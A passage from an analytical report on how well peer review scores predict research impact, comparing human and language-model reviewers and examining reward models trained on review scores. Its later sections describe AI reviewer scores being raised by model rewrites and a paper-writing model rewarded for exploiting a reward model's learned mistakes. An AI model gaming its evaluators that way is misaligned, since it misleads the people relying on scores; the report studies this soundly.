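The NeurIPS correlations, which Hoepner and colleagues call negligible, are small but clearly above zero, given more than 2,000 papers a year. The 2014 sample was too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from zero, so the absence of a correlation that year probably doesn't mean that the scores of accepted papers carried no information. Range restriction would reduce a correlation of 0.29 across all submissions to about the 0.15 found at ICLR.

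Differences between fields may hide some of the relationship, since a good paper on an unfashionable topic gets few citations. When Hoepner and colleagues separated ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

Tran and colleagues also reported that the correlation across all ICLR submissions fell from 0.58 in 2017 to 0.47 in 2020, and took this as one sign that review was getting worse. But the 2020 papers had been public for at most about a year when the team counted citations, while the 2017 papers had been out for at least three years. Early citation counts are noisy, so the correlation would be lower for recent papers even if reviewers had not changed.

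### Influence that citations may miss

A paper that refines a popular method and a paper that starts a new line of work can have the same number of citations. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to measure the second kind of influence for 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The method gives each paper two positions on a map of citations between ICLR papers, one based on the work it builds on and one based on the work that builds on it. The further apart these positions are, the more "disruptive" the paper.

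Review scores had essentially no correlation with this measure of disruptiveness (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average. If the measure is sound, reviewers can't recognise research that will change a field's direction.

The measure has weaknesses, though. It identifies the most-cited papers fairly well, but it ranks an ICLR Best Paper winner, on a method for generating images, in only the 26th percentile, because later work stayed close to that paper. It also covers only 62% of the papers and doesn't count citations from outside ICLR. Papers from 2024 and 2025 have had little time to influence anything. The low agreement with review scores could therefore be the fault of the reviewers or of the measure.

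*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), a smaller study of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, compared human scores with scores from five ways of using language models as reviewers. Human scores tracked citations better than the models' scores did, with one partial exception, in which a model scored papers five at a time. Human scores therefore contain some information about future citations that these systems did not extract from a title and abstract or a summary.

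### Two readings of the same NIH grants

Studies of grant review avoid the problem of acceptance by comparing only funded applications. Applicants who get no money may never do the proposed research, so comparing funded with unfunded applications would mostly measure the effect of the money.

In a 2015 *Science* paper, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score by ranking it against others that the same panel reviewed, and a lower score is better. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers.

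Applicants with strong records tend to get good scores and to do well afterwards, so a correlation between scores and later influence might only reflect those records. To test this, Li and Agha added controls in steps. Among grants judged by the same panel in the same year, a score about 10 points worse was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. Controlling for the applicant's earlier publications reduced this to 15.2%, and adding degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity reduced it to 14.8%. Most of the relationship therefore seems to come from something reviewers saw in the proposal, or at least something that isn't in an applicant's CV.

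The same 10-point difference in scores was also associated with 7% fewer papers, 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations, and 14% fewer patents. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren saw it as good news that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. Many of the grants had scores worse than the 20th percentile, which the NIH by then seldom funded, so they kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better.

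Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you pick one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers might just identify the top 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among them at random or according to its own priorities.

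The two results are compatible because scores can go with large average differences in citations and still explain very little of the variation between individual grants. Fang and colleagues found that each one-point worsening in score went with 9.6 fewer citations. A worsening of one standard deviation, about 5.6 points in their sample, therefore went with about 54 fewer citations. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of about 600. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, and squaring that gives the 1%.

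For a funder with thousands of grants, the average matters. Two groups of 1,000 grants whose scores differ by 10 points would differ by about 96 citations per grant, compared with an average of 291 for the NIH grants in Li and Agha's data. If a funder chose the better-scored half of the top 20% instead of a random half, the chosen grants' scores would be about 5 points better on average, which corresponds to about 48 more citations per grant. A lottery among the top 20% would therefore give up roughly a sixth of the average grant's citations in exchange for less reviewing time and any gain in fairness.

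Range restriction played a part here too, because cutting the sample at 20 nearly halved the spread of scores. The result doesn't mean that reviewers are worse at judging strong applications, because the loss of 9.6 citations per point is about 3% of the average, a steeper decline than the 2% per point that Li and Agha found over the whole range before adding controls. They also reported that scores were most informative among the very best applications.

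Fang and colleagues disagree. They say that only scores of 2 or better stood out and that scores from 3 to 20 couldn't be used to distinguish between applications. But they tested whether grants at each score differed significantly from grants at every worse score, including the next one. With about 4,900 grants at each score, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring scores is about 12 citations, larger than the 9.6-citation difference they would need to detect. So a steady decline from 3 to 20 would usually fail this test.

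Some smaller studies found no relationship between review scores and later influence. *Research Funding*, which argues for a modified lottery, cites two of them, one covering more than 400 grant renewals at one NIH institute and the other covering 1,492 grants at another institute. A study of 400 grants would miss a correlation of 0.09 more often than not. The larger study would usually detect it, so its result is some evidence that scores predict less in some fields than in others.

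All of these studies leave out the applications that the NIH turned down. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH was systematically rejecting high-potential work, because better scores went with more influential research among funded grants. But they were extrapolating from those grants, and a bias against a particular kind of proposal could exist below the funding line without affecting the trend above it.

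### Authors who rank their own papers

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether authors, who work on a paper for months, can predict which of their papers will be influential better than reviewers, who spend a few hours on each. Just after the ICML 2023 submission deadline, the team emailed everyone who had submitted and asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. An author who ranks papers can't claim that all of them are excellent. The team received rankings from 1,342 researchers, covering 2,592 papers.

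The researchers then counted citations over the 16 months from the start of the conference. They could match 1,527 papers, ranked by 797 authors. The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20.0 citations, twice as many as the ones they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions, and 15 were accepted by ICML.

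Su and colleagues compared the two predictors by splitting each author's papers into a high and a low one, first by the author's ranking and then by the final review score:

| Papers | Predictor | Mean citations, high | Mean citations, low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (280 authors) | Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 0.009 |
| Accepted (280 authors) | Review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 0.13 |
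| Rejected (343 authors) | Author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.0008 |
| Rejected (343 authors) | Review score | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.65 |

They concluded that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this conclusion is fragile. The most-cited paper had 979 citations, and its authors ranked it first, but it had a lower review score than their other submissions. With 280 authors, it adds about 3.5 citations to the mean of its group. If the authors' other papers had few citations, removing it would shrink the gap in mean citations between high- and low-rated papers from 13.5 to about 10 for authors' rankings and widen it from 7.9 to about 11.4 for review scores, which would make review scores the better predictor.

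The pattern is the same for the table's more typical papers. A quarter of the papers in the high group had at least 21 citations, and a quarter of those in the low group had at least 15, whether Su and colleagues grouped papers by authors' rankings or by final review scores. Looking only at accepted papers also narrows the range of review scores but not of authors' rankings, the same problem as in the 2014 comparison of quality and confidence.

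The evidence is better for rejected papers, where authors' favourites had nearly twice as many citations and review scores made almost no difference. A single outlier can't explain this contrast, because the most-cited rejected paper was in the high group under both predictors. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not bother to distinguish carefully between papers they have decided to reject.

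Authors could also make their own predictions come true by promoting their favourite papers. Su and colleagues found that authors had posted their top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers online at about the same time, on average four days apart, and that the results held without self-citations. Top-ranked papers also had more than twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones in the first two months after the conference began, which Su and colleagues consider too soon for publicity at the conference to have had much effect. But authors could have promoted their favourites earlier, since more than half of the papers were online before authors received their reviews. They could also have put extra work into code, talks and follow-up papers for the project they liked best.

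The papers that authors ranked low were more likely to have already been rejected by another conference, so part of the authors' advantage may come from having seen earlier reviews rather than from scientific insight.

The sample was also self-selected. About 30% of the authors with several submissions gave rankings, and according to *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), those with more papers were less likely to do so.

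The authors who took part had no reason to rank their papers dishonestly, because the rankings did not affect decisions. If rankings counted, an author might try to help a borderline paper by ranking it above one sure to be accepted. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to commentators on the experiment, accepts that incentives in real use may be more complicated than the theory assumes.

ICML began using authors' rankings of their own papers in 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) presents the rankings as a way to find low-quality reviews. When review scores differ widely from an author's ranking, ICML flags the paper so that its area chair can look more closely. This is a cautious use of the evidence, since a misleading ranking takes up some of an area chair's time but doesn't decide the outcome. The organisers are also running a randomised experiment on how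 the number of papers an author ranks affects the results.

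## AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

A language model can review and score a paper in minutes. To evaluate these reviews, researchers usually compare the model's verdict with the one human reviewers gave the same paper, then check whether the model agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. They get the rate of agreement between humans from consistency experiments, usually the one at NeurIPS 2021.

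### Matching the verdict

Early comparisons, from 2023 on, were mostly about finding mistakes. Dudík and co-authors cite work in which language models identified errors in short papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) compared acceptance decisions instead. It presented a system that writes machine learning papers on its own, and its developers built an automated reviewer on GPT-4o because they needed a cheap way to judge the output. Tested on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, the reviewer matched 70% of the conference's decisions. The developers compared this with a human figure of 73% from NeurIPS 2021.

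The 73% is an easy target. It is based on the 764 duplicated papers that authors did not withdraw, and it measures how often one committee's decisions matched the other's. One committee accepted 206 of these papers (27%), so someone who rejected all 764 without reading them would have matched 73.0% of its decisions. The other committee matched 73.4%. It did better than chance at picking out the accepted papers, choosing 99 of the 206, while a lottery accepting the same number of papers would have chosen about 53. Raw accuracy hides this because most of the matches are papers that both committees rejected.

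The developers also reported F1, on which their reviewer scored 0.57 and the humans 0.49, a result they called "superhuman". For accept/reject verdicts, F1 is the number of papers that both judges accept, divided by the average length of their two lists. It gives no credit for shared rejections, but a judge can raise it by accepting more papers:

| Judge of the 764 papers | Share accepted | Verdicts matched | F1 |
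|---|---|---|---|
| The other NeurIPS committee | 26% | 73.4% | 0.49 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 73.0% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 27.0% | 0.42 |
| Judges as well as the other committee, but accepts more | 40% | 69% | 0.53 |

The last row assumes that scores follow a normal curve. Unlike the NeurIPS committees, the automated reviewer did not have to keep roughly to an acceptance quota. Much of its advantage on F1 could therefore come from accepting papers more readily. Some could also come from the mix of papers, because F1 tends to rise when more of the reference decisions are acceptances.

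*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later account of the same project, uses a fairer test. It compares verdicts on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so rejecting everything scores only 50%. It also separates papers from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, since the model might have seen the decisions on older papers. The automated reviewer matched the decisions on 69.1% of papers from before the cutoff and 66.0% of those from after it, while humans matched about 66% in both cases. The difference between the model and the humans has a margin of error of five to six percentage points, mostly because the human sample has only 412 papers. The data are therefore compatible with the model being as good as the humans or several points worse.

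The same paper reports that its reviewer beats the average human reviewer on F1, but the human figure comes from whole committees. If the model matches a committee, the result is more impressive than the paper suggests. However, another committee often reverses such decisions, and a model could match them by recognising what accepted papers tend to look like.

### Matching the scores

Asking which of two pieces of work is better avoids the problem with low acceptance rates, because a guess is right half the time. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge research ideas that 26 language models had generated from those papers. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered each idea's novelty,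 feasibility and probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

Three AI judges then rated ideas with the same instructions and scales. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any scale. The judges put most ideas in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes barely changed this. Bao and colleagues also tested whether existing models could tell which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. The best one was right 55% of the time for probability, 53% for feasibility and 49% for novelty.

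The human baseline comes from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. In pairs of papers from the same conference, the paper that scored higher with one set of reviewers also scored higher with other reviewers 61.0% of the time. Under the quality-plus-noise model, this corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, in line with the estimates for conferences and grants.

Bao and colleagues report that a model they trained on the scientists' ratings exceeded this human benchmark, with 62% to 69% of pairs right in biology and 62% to 67% in social science. But the model predicted which of two short ideas one scientist would choose, whereas in the conference data different people usually scored the two papers, so a harsh reviewer of one paper could reverse their order. This lowers the human figure, which would probably be higher if measured on the scientists' task. The scientists also preferred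 ideas that resembled their own, so a model that agrees with them may partly be reproducing that preference.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) compared human and model scores for whole papers. They had six language models review each of 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, about a third of which were rejected, under five prompts. Two human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper correlated at 0.264. The best model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.281, averaged over prompts. Hatzel and colleagues conclude that agreement between models and humans is comparable to agreement between humans.

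That conclusion depends on how they matched the scores. They compared each model's score with the human score closest to it, but compared human reviewers with one another directly. Choosing the closest score produces a correlation by itself. If two reviewers correlate at 0.264, a judge giving random scores with the same average and spread as theirs would still correlate at nearly 0.4 with the closer of their two scores.

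Rejected papers give a cleaner comparison because most had only one human review, so there was no choice of which review to use. On these papers, the same model's correlation was 0.169 and the human correlation was 0.408. The human figure is based on only 26 papers, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.7.

The models' average error was also no better than that of a very crude judge. One that gave every paper a 2.5 would have missed the average human score by 0.68 points on a five-point scale. The best combination of model and prompt missed by 0.65, and most did worse than the constant. (Hatzel and colleagues give the human error as 0.25, but this figure is probably too low, because a paper with a single review seems to count as an error of zero.)

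AI reviewers can also be inconsistent. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four of the models three times on each paper with the same prompt, at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers. Changing the prompt shifted the average error by up to a quarter of a point, and no prompt was best for every model.

### Grant proposals from 1994

Funders rarely release proposals, so few such tests exist for grant reviewing. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, by Ulf Sandström and Mike Thelwall, uses 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council, which are available because Sweden gives the public access to official records. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold made these applications famous in 1997 by using them to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores.

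Sandström and Thelwall removed the applicants' personal information, translated the Swedish texts into English, and had six models score each proposal five times. A funder could run all six models on its own computers.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model with human experts | 0.22 |
| Model with another model | 0.34 |
| Human panel with another human panel | 0.62 |

The models fall well short by the usual test, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The human figure comes from comparing whole panels rather than individual reviewers, and it is based on only 26 proposals, with a range from 0.32 to 0.81. The experts were also scoring fellowships, for which they judged the applicant's competence, and they may have known the applicants because the research community was small.

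In Sandström and Thelwall's Swedish study, the models did about as well with only a proposal's title and summary as with the full text. They conclude that the models' scores are pattern-based guesses, not meaningful evaluations. The human scores are also a doubtful standard for judging the models. If the panels marked women down, a model that agreed with them perfectly would have reproduced the bias, and a fairer model would have looked less accurate.

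The study suggests using such scores for triage or for breaking ties. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses models for triage. The models flag the weakest proposals, two human experts look at them briefly, and a proposal misses full review only if both experts also judge it weak. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews the foundation needs.

### Reviews that resemble one another

In the Swedish data, models agreed with each other more than with people. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found the same for conference papers. For their ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, they had AI reviewers score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores.

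They also used software to score how similar the reviews were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81, and AI reviews 0.88. The gap was larger for reviews of different papers, where the average was 0.47 for humans, 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. This means the models were partly writing the same review whatever the paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in under 1%.

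*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* divided reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms and counted how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper, regardless of phrasing. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in this way, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

The gap between 21% of pairs of criticisms matching for AI reviews and 3% for human reviews exaggerates the difference, because human reviews had about nine criticisms each and AI reviews about four. Longer lists produce more pairs, most of which can't match. About 26% of the criticisms in one human review also appeared in another. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each and 21% of pairs matching must share most of their criticisms, so the difference is still large.

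An AI reviewer overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as another human did, so replacing one of three human reviewers with a model would reduce variety only slightly. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that the humans made, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans commented on.

Shared habits also make AI scores easier to change. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 60 papers, without adding any experiments, and gave the new versions to AI reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, with gains for reviewer models from both companies tested. Hatzel and colleagues found a weaker effect. After repeated AI edits limited to presentation, 36% of papers scored higher and 22% lower. When they rescored unedited papers, 27% scored higher and 28% lower. An editing prompt modelled on Baumann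 and colleagues' prompt produced no clear gain. Neither team had human reviewers score both versions, so some edits may have improved the papers by making them easier to read.

### Agreement without accuracy

*APRES* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing and revising papers, reports a version of the NeurIPS experiment with AI committees. They disagreed less than the human committees had in 2014 and 2021. The developers interpreted this as a strength, concluding that AI review gives a "more reliable and less random signal of paper quality".

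AI reviewers may be consistent, since a second AI committee would probably reach the same verdict as the first. That wouldn't show that their decisions are good, because committees that share a bias also agree with each other, and the disagreement rate depends on how many papers the committees accept.

The correlations from Baumann and colleagues show that agreement and accuracy can differ widely. Hatzel and colleagues give the correlation between two human reviewers in that data as 0.14. A model with a correlation of 0.15 therefore passes the usual test of agreeing with a human reviewer as well as another human does.

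But one reviewer doesn't make the decision, and averaging works differently for the two groups. Call the average score of an unlimited number of human reviewers the human consensus. If *c* is the correlation of one reviewer's score with that consensus, and *r* is the correlation between two reviewers of the same kind, a panel of *k* reviewers correlates with the consensus at

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

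For a human, *r* is 0.14 and *c* is its square root, 0.37. For an AI reviewer, *r* is 0.49 and *c* is 0.15/0.37, or 0.40.

| Reviewers in the panel | AI panel with human consensus | Human panel with human consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.57 | 1.00 |

One AI reviewer predicts the consensus as well as one human does. Three humans predict it better than three AI reviewers, and ten humans much better than ten AI reviewers, because the humans' errors partly cancel out and the models' shared errors don't. A consistency experiment would nevertheless make the AI reviewers look better. If each panel had three reviewers and accepted a quarter of papers, the flip rate would be about 37% between two AI panels and about 61% between two human panels.

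These figures are rough because the AI scores cover only 60 papers, but the Swedish grants give a similar result. For those grants, an unlimited number of models would correlate at about 0.48 with the human panels' consensus. The table also uses the human consensus as its standard, and that consensus can be wrong. In principle, the models could be converging on merit that people overlook.

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, reviews were judged by scientists' ratings rather than against human scores. The 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms in their own fields, recording whether each was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Agreement between reviewers did not count in a criticism's favor. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

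| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, even though they agreed with each other far more than the human reviewers did. This is the most direct evidence that agreement among models is a poor guide to accuracy. The models were still at least as accurate as the weakest human reviewer, and GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms that were good on all three counts. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

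The evidence that GPT-5.2 leads on the combined measure is weaker than the evidence that it falls short in correctness. The researchers limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, so each model could list only its strongest points, while human reviewers also listed minor ones, which lowered their share on the combined measure. The lead also depends heavily on ratings of significance, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three AI models, so the exact ranking matters less than the pattern.

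### Opinions of AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every paper that entered full review for its 2026 meeting an official AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a multi-stage system with web search and a tool for running code reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. The AI reviews were labeled as such. They had no scores or recommendations, so the pilot can't show whether the system would have chosen the same papers as the committee.

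Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one AI or human review. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

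The pooled comparison probably overstates the advantage of the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and authors whose papers were rejected may rate the human reviews harshly. Committee members also preferred AI reviews on some criteria, but by smaller margins. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

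Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the system was poor at judging novelty, significance and impact.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. They did not give the altered papers to human reviewers or count false alarms, so the result shows that a more elaborate system helps, but not how it compares with people.

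### Two rules at ICML 2026

Reviewers were already using language models whether or not conferences asked them to. ICML 2026 set up two rules on their use, and Dudík and co-authors, who worked with the organisers, tested the rules in a randomised trial. One rule banned language models throughout reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

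The trial covered 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either rule. It moved a random 10% of them (1,686) to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the looser rule. Separately, it randomly assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to the ban and 912 to the looser rule. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper.

| Outcome for papers | Ban | Limited use allowed |
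|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only review length differed noticeably, by about 7% in the comparison across papers and 5.5% in the comparison within papers. Area chairs rated reviews under the looser rule very slightly higher across papers but no higher within papers.

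Many reviewers broke the rules that the trial was testing. In an anonymous survey afterwards with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one forbidden use. AI-detection software classified only 48% of reviews by the randomised reviewers under the ban as written by humans, compared with 35% under the looser rule. Such software makes mistakes, but its results suggest that the two groups did not behave very differently.

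How large an effect the near-zero result can rule out depends on how many reviewers the rule influenced. Within papers, scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07. If the rule changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, as the detector suggests, their scores could have shifted by as much as half a point without the trial detecting it. If it changed the behaviour of 69%, as the survey suggests (91.5% reported using a model under the looser rule), the shift was at most about a tenth of a point.

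The published comparison also concerns average scores, which can stay the same while reviewers become more alike. If two reviewers of a paper consult the same model, their scores might move closer together without changing the average. A conference would then see more agreement within its committees and might mistake this for better reviewing, as it could when reviewers agree more after a discussion.

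### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with a language model on each paper, and it tracks more closely how they use the model. They use it through an interface built into OpenReview, which records everything they type and everything the model returns. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the reviewers' assignments. The experiment includes only reviewers who volunteer and papers whose authors have agreed.

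This avoids one weakness of the ICML trial, since the organisers will know how reviewers used the official tool, though reviewers in the unassisted condition could still use another model. But area chairs' ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. At ICML, ratings were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher for each extra 1,000 characters of review, and in an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators preferred reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything useful.

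The organisers could also use this design to answer the question about convergence that the ICML results leave open. With enough papers of each kind, they could compare how far apart the scores are when both reviewers are assisted and when neither is. To learn whether any extra agreement is worth having, they would also need to check accuracy, for example by planting errors or having experts rate individual criticisms.

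EMNLP 2026, a language technology conference, is testing AI reviews without letting them influence decisions. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors who opt in see an AI review only after they have replied to the human reviews, and then answer questions about how accurate and relevant it was.

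## Training and testing AI research systems on noisy expert judgment

Developers also use human verdicts on papers to train AI systems that propose ideas, plan experiments or write papers. Training requires a signal of which outputs are good. A computer can run a program's tests or check a proof, but it can't check whether a research question is worth asking, so developers use review scores, acceptance decisions and citations. These signals are as noisy as the consistency experiments suggest, and simple arithmetic can estimate the effect of the noise.

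### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Many reward models learn from pairs of outputs, because people find it easier to say which of two is better than to score each alone. The model reads an output and gives it a number. If the scores of two outputs differ by *d*, the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model) puts the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one at

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

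Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the model until the outputs that people preferred tend to get the higher scores. The developers then use this reward model to train a second model with a form of reinforcement learning. The second model produces several outputs for a task, the reward model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

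A reward model trained on reviewers' choices learns whatever helps predict those choices. If reviewers like both careful experiments and long papers, the model will give higher scores for both, because the choices alone don't show which preference is a mistake.

Bao and colleagues trained their model on scientists' ratings in this way, with an extra term that calls for a wider gap between the model's scores when a scientist's two ratings were further apart. Each scientist rated five ideas, which makes ten possible pairs, but the team used only the four pairs that were next to each other in the scientist's ranking. The other six follow from those four. When the team included them, the model matched about 90% of the comparisons it had trained on but fewer than 60% of new ones.

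### What the noise costs

The four results below are this report's own arithmetic, and each depends on simplifying assumptions.

Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time. Suppose every pair has a correct order, and each reviewer finds it with the same probability *p*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.61, which gives *p* = 0.73. Someone who knew the correct order of every pair would therefore match a single reviewer only 73% of the time, which is the noise ceiling for this kind of test.

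Given this ceiling, a model that matches reviewers on 65% of pairs orders 82% of them correctly, under the same assumptions. Any model more accurate than a single reviewer will match reviewers more often than they match each other, so doing so is a modest achievement. The ceiling is too high, because it assumes reviewers are equally reliable on every pair, and some pairs are much closer than others. If quality and noise are normally distributed, 61% agreement implies a ceiling of about 70%.

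Noise also increases the amount of data a model needs. Correct verdicts push the model's scores in the right direction and mistaken ones push them back, so the average verdict moves them only 2*p* − 1, or 0.47, times as far as an error-free verdict would. The random scatter stays about the same size, so the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(2*p* − 1)², or 4.5. By this estimate, 100,000 comparisons by reviewers are worth about 22,000 error-free ones. The extra comparisons cost little if they come from published reviews, but a lot if developers have to pay experts for each one.

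A noisy judge can still choose well among many outputs. Suppose a system writes 16 papers whose true quality and scores are both normally distributed. The best of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If the scores have reliability *r*, the paper with the highest score is on average √*r* × 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

| Judge | Reliability | Average gain in true quality |
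|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| A committee's average score | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| A perfect judge | 1 | 1.77 |

The first reliability is typical of estimates for a single NeurIPS reviewer, and the second is the correlation between the committees' average scores in 2014. A single reviewer achieves more than half of the possible gain.

All of this assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at ρ, the error in the average of *k* scores has variance

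σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first. In the earlier example, the variance of scores consists of 2 units of merit, 1 of a prejudice that all reviewers share, and 7 of private noise, so the error variance is 8 and ρ is 1/8.

| Reviewers | Error variance if errors were independent | Error variance with the shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
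| 10 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.07 |

In this example, choosing the best of 16 papers by one reviewer's score raises merit by 0.79 standard deviations and the trait that reviewers are biased toward by 0.56. With an unlimited number of reviewers, the gains are 1.44 and 1.02. Adding reviewers improves the choice on merit, but also makes it favour that trait more strongly.

Testing a model against human verdicts can't reveal this problem, because a model that learned the prejudice would score higher than one that judged merit alone. Averaging AI judges helps even less. If the human scores count as the truth, the correlations Baumann and colleagues measured imply an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.48 between AI reviewers, so averaging could remove at most about 52% of their error variance.

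### Training on decisions, scores and citations

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. They removed authors' names and used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would be right half the time. Their best model read images of the pages and predicted 68% of ICLR decisions correctly, 2.7 percentage points better than the best general-purpose model they tried. It was most accurate on the papers that reviewers had rated highest and lowest, and close to chance on those in between.

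They estimated the ceiling at 80.2% from the NeurIPS 2021 results. However, they combined the 23% disagreement rate for all duplicated papers with an acceptance rate of 26%, although the committees accepted only 22.7% of those papers. Repeating the calculation with matching figures gives a ceiling of about 79%, or about 76% if withdrawn papers are left out, as they are in the ICLR data. The model is therefore closer to the ceiling than they suggest. But it read versions of the papers that authors had revised during the discussion, some with the changes in coloured text, which may have hinted at how the discussion went.

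The models' scores can also serve as a target. *ReviewRL* (2025) describes an AI reviewer rewarded for giving ratings close to the human average. Its developers chose training papers with very high or very low scores, partly to stop the model from giving every paper a middling rating. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained first on 20,861 papers and their reviews, then with a reward based on citations. Its developers wanted ratings that would track a paper's later influence, because reviewers had rejected some papers that went on to be highly cited. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes CycleResearcher, a system in which one model learns to imitate human review scores and its scores then serve as the reward for training another model to write manuscripts. This training can reward the second model for exploiting any mistakes the first learned from reviewers.

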